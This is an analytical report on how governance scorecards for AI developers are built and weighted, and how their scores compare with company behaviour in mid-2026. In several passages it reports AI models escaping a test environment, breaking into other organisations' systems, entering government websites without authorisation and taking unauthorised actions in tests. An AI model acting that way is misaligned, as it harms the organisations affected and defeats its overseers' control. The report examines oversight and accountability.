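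Gillan, Hartzell and Starks examined more than 2,000 firms and found that those with more independent boards tended to have more takeover defences. Bhagat and colleagues interpret this to mean that independent boards and the threat of takeover can substitute for each other. If so, an index that deducts points for takeover defences might underrate companies with strong boards. The study didn't test whether firms with both features performed better, though, so it is weaker evidence about which formula to use.

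### How much the weights matter

An average can also give one dimension more weight. With 60 per cent on leadership and 40 on checks, A scores 56, B scores 50 and C scores 44. Reversing the weights reverses the order, so whether A or C ranks first depends on which dimension the scorer thinks is more important.

The geometric mean is less sensitive in this example. Its weighted formula, L^0.6 × E^0.4, gives scores of 46 for A, 50 for B and 35 for C. Company A overtakes B only when leadership has more than about 66 per cent of the weight.

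The OECD handbook says that weights are value judgements, whatever method produces them, and that weighting everything equally is still a choice of weights. To show their effect, it ranks 23 countries on the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index using five weighting methods. Norway's rank ranges from 5th to 16th, and South Korea's from 2nd to 6th. Even a stable ranking can hide a weakness. Finland is first under all five methods (jointly under one), yet it scores only 19 out of 100 for patents.

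One of the five methods, called "benefit of the doubt", gives each country the weights that produce its highest score. No country can complain of unfair weighting, but the method can fail to separate the leaders clearly. It ties Finland, Sweden and the United States for first place, and it would give A, B and C full marks.

Examples with invented companies can exaggerate how much the choice of formula matters. On the re-sorted SaferAI marks, with checks inside the company included, Anthropic has 47 for accountability and 51 for checks, G42 has 50 and 35, and OpenAI has 24 and 40. Anthropic ranks first, G42 second and OpenAI third whether the formula is the average, the geometric mean or the lower of the two scores. A weighted average gives the same order as long as accountability has between about 17 and 84 per cent of the weight.

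If only checks outside the company count, the scores for checks become 76, 48 and 24. Anthropic still leads on the average, by 62 to G42's 49. Under the lower-score rule, G42 leads by 48 to 47, because Anthropic's much higher score for checks no longer counts. A scorer can run these comparisons in a few minutes and should publish them, so readers know which parts of the ranking depend on the scorer's choices.

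### What a governance grade does in the AI Safety Index

Governance makes up a sixth of the Future of Life Institute's overall score. Anthropic scores 2.66 overall and has a B for governance, which is worth 3.0. An F, worth 0, would lower its overall score by 0.50 to 2.16, a C instead of a C+. It would then fall behind OpenAI, at 2.28, but stay ahead of Google DeepMind, at 2.01. An A+, worth 4.3, would raise Anthropic's overall score by 0.22 to 2.88, a B-.

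The worst possible governance score would lower the leading company's overall grade by one step, and the best possible score would raise it by one step. (The experts' average behind the B may be a little above 3.0, but not by enough to change either result.) Giving governance this little weight is defensible in an index of general safety practice, which also has to cover testing, current harms and much else. The overall grade is unsuitable for a reader who thinks bad governance would undermine the other five domains.

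Company structure counts for even less. If an expert weighted the four governance indicators equally, structure would make up one twenty-fourth of the overall score. Going from the worst mark to the best on structure would add 0.18, less than the 0.3 between the closest grades on the scale. The handbook warns that equal weights at one level can produce unequal weights at another, and the index is an example. Information sharing has ten indicators, so if they were also weighted equally, each would make up one sixtieth of the overall score. A governance indicator would then count two and a half times as much as an information sharing indicator, only because governance has fewer of them.

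### When one failing should count against everything

Some failings seem too serious to be offset by good marks elsewhere. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Meta scored at least 60 per cent overall but 0 for protecting its model weights from theft or leaks. A reader who saw only the total would not know that Meta had offered no evidence on that promise.

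A geometric mean of the eight scores would expose this, but crudely. A single zero makes the mean zero, and 11 of the 16 companies scored 0 on model weights. Meta would tie at zero with Apple, which scored 13 per cent overall. Some of these companies mostly don't develop models, and others may protect their weights without saying how, so the geometric mean would give a company zero overall because of one gap in the evidence.

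The lower score has a similar weakness because it depends entirely on one mark. If company A's checks deserve 25 instead of 20, correcting the mark adds 2.5 to A's average, nearly 5 to its geometric mean and 5 to its lower score. A scorer who uses the geometric mean or the lower score should therefore put most of her effort into checking the weaker mark. She can also set a floor of 1 for the marks in the geometric mean, so that a company with 0 and 100 gets 10 instead of 0.

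*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) rates how 135 countries govern AI. It applies a penalty to a country's final score if there is credible evidence that the government uses AI systems that pose an unacceptable risk, so well-written policies can't fully hide what the government is doing.

A scorecard for companies could subtract points when leaders have overridden a check or dismissed the person who objected. With a penalty of 10 points, company A's entry might read "50, minus 10 for overriding its safety group". Readers who think 10 is too harsh can add it back. The size of the penalty is a value judgement, like the weights. The scorer also has to avoid counting the same event again in the marks for each check.

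### The record of corporate governance ratings

Investors have used single numbers to rate corporate governance since the early 2000s. The best known came from three economists, Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, who counted 24 company rules and state laws affecting shareholders' power over managers. A company got one point for each provision that restricted shareholders, and one for each of two protective provisions it lacked. All points counted equally, although most of the provisions were defences against takeovers.

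Bhagat and colleagues report that during the 1990s an investor who bought the companies with the fewest points and sold those with the most would have earned 8.5 per cent a year more than standard models predict. The three economists were careful not to claim that good governance had caused the extra return, but commercial rating firms were less cautious. Many worried customers turned to those firms after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001.

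Later studies weakened the finding. One found that only six of the 24 provisions were significantly linked to performance when examined separately. Another found that all the significant extra returns came between 1997 and 1999, and that the same investment lost much of its value over the next four years. Bhagat and Bolton tested several indices on about 1,500 large American companies, allowing for the possibility that performance also shapes governance. Some indices were related to the next year's profits, but none was consistently related to stock returns.

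Bhagat and colleagues conclude that no single measure of governance is best for every company. If they had to pick one, they would use the value of the shares held by the typical independent director rather than an index. For an AI developer, the same shareholding would count as a conflict of interest. The two views are compatible because Bhagat and Bolton were trying to predict financial results, not safety. An AI scorecard therefore can't simply borrow indicators that worked for investors.

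Commercial ratings did little better. Daines and colleagues compared four of them, all from 2005, and found surprisingly little correlation, which raises doubts about whether they were all measuring the same thing. The most prominent rating came from Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises investors on how to vote. The firm chose and weighted some 64 variables using more than 4,000 statistical tests, but its rating had virtually no ability to predict later lawsuits, corrected accounts or performance. Some of the other ratings predicted these outcomes modestly, though far less well than their sellers claimed.

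The basic difficulty is construct validity, or whether an index measures what it is named after. *Corporate Governance Indices and Construct Validity* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) notes that research on corporate governance rarely addresses this. Governance is abstract, so researchers have to measure it through facts they can observe. Splitting the score in two helps, because "who can remove the chief executive" is a more definite question than "how good is the governance". But two scores may still be too few. In one study that Bhagat and colleagues cite, 39 features of corporate governance fell into 14 dimensions, most of which had no significant link with the accounting results under study. A scorer who publishes two numbers should therefore also publish the individual marks used to calculate them.

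### The case for a single number

The OECD handbook reports that people who favour a single number believe it attracts the media and, through them, policymakers. A table of ten marks for each of nine companies is unlikely to make a headline. A single grade also lets readers follow a company over time, and an executive who sees that a rival has a better grade may ask her staff why.

Daines and colleagues cite a survey that suggests this pressure works. Directors of public companies named Institutional Shareholder Services as the third strongest influence on their boards, after institutional investors and analysts. They also treated a low governance rating as a reason to monitor their company more closely, almost as strong a reason as missing analysts' profit forecasts.

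This is also a problem, because the directors were responding to ratings with little or no predictive value. Anecdotal evidence suggests that some managers changed their companies' practices to get better ratings. Such pressure is useful only if the easiest way to raise the score also makes the company safer, and averaging makes this less likely. For example, a company could add about six points to its leadership score, and so about three to its average, by publishing the criteria for the chief executive's job. Giving a board committee a veto over releases would be much harder, and the company could put it off and still raise its average.

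The OECD publishes composite indices, though it acknowledges that users often misinterpret them when it is unclear how they were made. A full explanation of the method helps, but most people who see a grade in a news story will never read it.

Two numbers aren't much harder to read than one, and patients already manage with two for blood pressure. "80 for leadership, 20 for checks" fits in a headline and shows the company what to fix. Journalists can also write about two rankings, and a company that leads one may be embarrassed by its place in the other.

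A two-way chart does the same for several companies at once and can also show uncertainty. Anthropic's leadership score on paper is 50, or 56 if changing its trust turns out to require its directors' consent, so the scorer can draw a short bar between the two values instead of a dot. A hollow marker can show where a company would stand if legal supervision counted. Linden, whose founder needs a public supervisor's signature for every release, would have a solid marker near the bottom and a hollow one near the top.

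If one company leads on both scores, a reader can call it better without choosing any weights. On SaferAI's marks, Anthropic leads OpenAI on both, whichever boundary the scorer uses. When each company leads on one dimension, as G42 and Anthropic do, the scores don't show which is better, and combining them with a formula would only hide the disagreement about which dimension matters more.

Some users need a single answer. A ministry choosing a supplier has to say yes or no, and a pass mark on each dimension suits that decision because the ministry can state its minimum requirements in advance. A newspaper that insists on a ranking could use the lower score and name the dimension it came from, such as "20, for checks". Company C would also get 20, but its entry would say "for leadership", so readers would know that the two companies have different problems.

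## Testing the scores against what companies did

A rating can use a sensible formula and still fail to predict how a company will behave, as the best-known commercial rating of corporate governance did. To test whether a scorecard for AI developers predicts behavior better, a scorer can record the scores on one date and compare them with what the companies did afterwards.

### Fixing the date and coding the events

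The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its Summer 2026 index on 3 June. Readers can therefore test its governance grades, such as Anthropic's B and OpenAI's C, against later events. The experts who assigned the grades received the evidence that day, but the institute doesn't say when they finished, so some may have known about events in mid-June when they graded.

The leadership marks for Anthropic and OpenAI rely on facts from as late as November 2026, so a scorer would have to wait for events in 2027 to test them.

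For each event, the scorer asks who knew about the problem, who decided what to do, and who could have compelled that decision. She then records whether the leaders acted by their own choice, a check inside the company stopped them, or an outside body did. An outside body counts only if it had the power to compel the company and used it. The scorer records bad publicity in a note, because almost every decision by a large AI company follows some kind of pressure. Two people should code the events separately, since companies often announce a decision without saying who made it.

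The scorer also has to write down beforehand what each score predicts. OpenAI announced more pauses in training than Anthropic that summer, which makes OpenAI look better if she counts a pause as a sign of careful leadership, but worse if she counts it as a sign that something had gone wrong. If she chooses the interpretation afterward, she can make either company's grade look right.

### Six events from June to September 2026

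| Event | Who knew | Who decided | Who could have compelled it | What acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A US order of 12 June leads Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon's researchers, then the government, then Anthropic | The Commerce Department | The department, which did | Outside body |
| OpenAI and Anthropic disclose in July that their models broke into other organisations' systems | OpenAI and its victim at the time; Anthropic only after searching its records | Each company | Disputed | Leaders' own choice |
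| Anthropic halts cyber evaluations and some training after the breaches | Anthropic, which published an account on 31 August | Anthropic, which names nobody | Its board, in principle | Leaders' own choice |
| OpenAI announces in August that it paused some training for two weeks | OpenAI | OpenAI; Altman gave the reasons | Its board, in principle | Leaders' own choice |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most advanced models in late September | OpenAI | OpenAI, which names nobody | Its board, in principle | Leaders' own choice |
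| OpenAI delays GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September | OpenAI's researchers, who raised concerns | OpenAI, which names nobody | Its board, in principle | Inside check, probably |

Leaders acted by their own choice in four of the six events, though often the only evidence for this is that a company said "we". A board may have been involved without the company mentioning it.

The events also don't test the two dimensions equally. We can tell that a check is strong when it stops leaders who want to go ahead, but if they already want to stop, we can't tell whether the board could have made them. Of the six events, only the June order involved a documented disagreement between leaders and a check.

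### The order that stopped Fable 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 has stronger safeguards and is for the public, while Mythos 5 is for selected partners. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government then learned that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable's safeguards. On 12 June, the government barred all foreign nationals from both models using export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to a technology. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

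*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. Anthropic said it would comply with the government's order but disagreed with it (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions such as reporting malicious activity, and that the Commerce Department can reimpose the restrictions if the company breaks its commitments.

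This is strong evidence of an external check, but neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has an indicator for export controls. A scorer who listed only AI laws would have missed them too. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in how the United States uses these controls. The controls can also apply to other American developers. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that when the government let OpenAI begin a limited preview of GPT-5.6 later that month, the company objected to this kind of approval becoming the norm. Export controls therefore belong in the separate column for law, where they would raise both companies' marks.

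The order also shows a weakness in summarising a check by its lowest mark. The Commerce Department took a leading model off the market in one evening, yet its lowest mark on the five-property scale is 1, the same as for the Illinois audit. The department gets 4 for independence and 3 for power, because it can force a company to withdraw a model. It gets 1 for access, because officials had tested Fable's safeguards from outside, and 1 for duty, because it was not required to act.

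The low marks point to a real problem, because a body with great power and limited access can stop the wrong thing. Anthropic said the order gave no specific reasons. The company's later tests found that several weaker models could identify the same software flaws. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre had found Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong. All of this comes from the company the order hurt, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* notes that the politics behind the reversal remain unclear. The scorer can record that the check worked without deciding whether the government was right to use it.

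### Pauses the companies chose

In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, it announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman said the decision followed OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' abilities outpaced its safety work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) adds that OpenAI moved resources towards safety.

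OpenAI also gave its staff a narrower power to stop work. If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This power deserves credit as an inside check because staff can use it without waiting for the chief executive. But it covers individual activities, and the account mentions nothing that would prevent the leaders from changing the rule.

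*OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that by September Altman was discussing a voluntary pause that OpenAI might coordinate with its rivals. Later that month, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models without an agreement with its rivals. It had just disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation.

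The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra a few days later is the best evidence for a check inside the company. Associated Press' *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". On the scale for checks, the researchers score 2 for record of use, because they objected and the company changed its plans. The delay doesn't show that they could have blocked the release if Altman had wanted it. OpenAI also announced the delay a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, so safety may not have been the only consideration.

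Anthropic's pause was less visible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company halted outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after three security breaches, and briefly halted its own cyber evaluations. It also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) presented the training pause as news, although OpenAI had announced its own pause two weeks earlier. Anthropic's account mentions no role for its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

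Halting the evaluations weakened governance, because outside testers are a check on the developer. Anthropic has since resumed the tests and asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain security practices. The practices seem sensible, but Anthropic wrote them for the testers who are meant to check it.

These pauses count modestly in favour of both companies' leaders. They involved some sacrifice, since OpenAI said its tighter security had delayed research. But they came after the models had broken into other organisations' systems, and the leaders decided how long to stop and what would justify starting again.

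### Pledges that leaders can rewrite

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached stated danger limits. Anthropic's February 2026 framework commits it only to considering a pause, depending on what its competitors do. OpenAI's framework also lets it adjust its requirements in response to competitors.

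The February change is a useful test of older scores. SaferAI had given Anthropic a high mark partly because it promised to consult its trust on policy changes, and Anthropic then replaced the framework that contained the promise. The trustees may have agreed with the change or objected without being able to stop it. Consulting them didn't preserve the pledge in either case, so a scorer shouldn't treat consultation as a veto.

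The institute raised Anthropic's governance grade between the last two editions, although the company weakened its pledge to pause in between. The institute covers pause pledges under safety frameworks, so its experts could criticise the weaker pledge there and still raise the governance grade.

A serious argument for conditional pledges is that if a careful company stops alone, a less careful one may take the lead, and the world may be no safer. The institute's reviewers reply that when every developer waits for the others, none has to stop first. In June, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow down or pause, but only if well-funded rivals in several countries stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would judge it.

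Both companies paused some work over the summer without the agreement they had asked for, which shows that a company can stop alone when it wants to. But each was responding to its own security failures, so the pauses don't settle whether one company's restraint encourages another's.

A scorer can add an entry for who must consent before a company weakens a commitment. If the executives can weaken it alone, the commitment scores 0 as a constraint on them, however firmly they worded it. But a commitment that is hard to weaken may also be hard to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

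### Whistleblowing policies and what happened to employees

The institute's reviewers found that several companies' treatment of whistleblowers didn't match their policies. The table compares the policy marks with the cases on the institute's grading sheet. One of the 29 policy items, shown in the middle column, is whether a company states that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements can't prevent employees from raising safety concerns.

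| Company | Policy quality, out of 10 | Limits on silencing agreements, out of 10 | Cases the institute lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | 9 | None publicly reported since the Summer 2025 edition |
| Google | 5.6 | 9 | An engineer claims unfair dismissal after protesting against military work, which Google disputes |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | 7 | It dismissed an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
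| Meta | 4.7 | 0 | It enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0 | In 2021 it dismissed an employee who had publicly accused her manager of sexual assault |

The 0 in the middle column was a warning, although Meta's average looks reasonable beside its record. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that stops the former director from promoting her book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. Good marks on other items, such as staff training, had offset the 0 on the item that mattered most in her case. Scorers can avoid hiding this kind of compensation within a single indicator by publishing the items separately.

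The other cases are harder to interpret. An OpenAI employee lost her job after opposing a product, but the order of events doesn't show whether her opposition was the reason. The sheet also includes a Google sales employee who claimed retaliation for whistleblowing, but a judge later dismissed all her claims. A scorer should therefore distinguish an allegation from a ruling, although a tribunal may take years to decide and the company may have changed its practices by then.

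Of the nine companies, three of the four with the best policies have recent complaints or disputes on the sheet, while DeepSeek and Z.ai scored 0 for policy and have no reported cases. Good policies are unlikely to cause retaliation, so a mechanical comparison would be misleading. Journalists and courts may look more closely at some companies than at others, and employees without a safe way to complain may keep quiet.

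### When companies write policies to earn marks

Companies can use published criteria to decide what to improve, but also what to write. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition, so a company could prepare for most of the next one by drafting suitable documents. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already influencing companies' internal discussions. Outsiders can't easily tell whether those discussions lead companies to improve their practices or only their survey answers.

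One remedy is to give a written policy at most half marks until someone outside the company confirms that staff follow it. That would require an outside audit of every company, which is expensive. A cheaper remedy is to change some indicators in each edition without announcing the changes, but that makes a company's grades harder to compare over time.

### When openness makes a company look worse

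In its August account, Anthropic admitted that its staff had dismissed some warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It also disclosed that it had frozen changes to those environments for about a month in April. A rival with the same problems could have kept a cleaner public record by publishing nothing.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows about the July breaches only because the companies chose to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered the breaches or required the companies to report them. That may be slightly too strong. Hugging Face noticed suspicious activity itself, and California has required developers to report certain incidents since January. In August the UK's AI Security Institute,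 a government body, reported unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 during the institute's own tests. But a company can't report a breach it doesn't know about, and Anthropic missed its breaches for months.

A scorer can give separate marks for an incident and for how it became public. A company that reports its own failure would lose points for the failure and gain some for the report, while a company with no published incidents would be marked "unknown" instead of getting a clean record. Companies could exploit this by reporting trivial faults, so the scorer would have to judge how serious each reported fault was.

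### Taking the company's word

The institute says it can't verify individual companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Even an honest company may not know enough to report accurately. Anthropic later admitted that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misconduct this severe by its models.

Each mark could carry a label showing whether its evidence comes from the company, an outsider, or both. The labels would be easy to add, but many marks would be based only on the company's word, and readers might reasonably ask why the scorecard uses them to rank companies.

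Better evidence has to come from people with access to the developers. Freedman and Hadfield support the FRONTIER Act because it would license independent organisations to judge whether developers' safety frameworks keep catastrophic risks within acceptable limits. Depending on its final wording, however, the bill could mean losing the Illinois audits.

### Mistral's objection

Mistral came last in the index and told AFP that the framework didn't suit its approach, according to NDTV. Mistral releases its models' weights, so customers can modify a model and add their own safeguards. In a statement to Axios, it argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is itself a risk, and that open models check that power.

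Some of this is fair, because an order to withdraw a model can't do much once thousands of people have copies. A scorer who rewards the power to withdraw will therefore undervalue other checks on an open developer. Outside researchers can also examine an open model without the company's permission, so the developer deserves credit for access. But those researchers can't stop the company from releasing the model, and a veto before release matters even more for open models because their release can't be undone.

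The objection doesn't explain Mistral's F for governance. An open developer can publish its whistleblowing policy and say who can dismiss its chief executive. Mistral says it has a formal whistleblowing policy, but the institute couldn't find a public copy, and the company didn't answer the survey. Three Chinese developers of open models ranked above Mistral.

A scorer could use separate indicators for the release decisions of open and closed developers, and the same indicators for everything else. This would make the two groups harder to rank together, and a company that releases only some of its models openly might argue for whichever set of indicators gave it the higher score.

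Mistral's complaint also raises the question of who does the grading. Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. If the institute added experts who disagree and published each panelist's grades, readers could see how much the result depends on the panel. But some experts might be less candid if companies could see their grades.

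### Too few companies to support a prediction

All six events involve Anthropic or OpenAI. A score unrelated to behaviour would still put two companies in the right order half the time. With three companies, it would get the whole order right one time in six, and with five, one time in 120. Nine companies would be enough to detect a very strong relationship, but several of them publish so little that a scorer couldn't code their decisions.

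The events are also connected. OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found the breaches that preceded its pause. The Hugging Face incident also contributed to OpenAI's August pause. Counting the events as separate successes or failures would exaggerate how much evidence there is.

A scorer can publish the six events as case studies without calculating a success rate. She can also write down predictions for the coming year, such as which companies will release a model after their own safety staff object, and have someone else code the results. Collecting enough cases would take several years, and the companies and indicators would keep changing during that time. Adding cases from banking or aviation would be quicker, but a rule that restrains a bank's chief executive may not restrain a founder who controls an AI company's votes.
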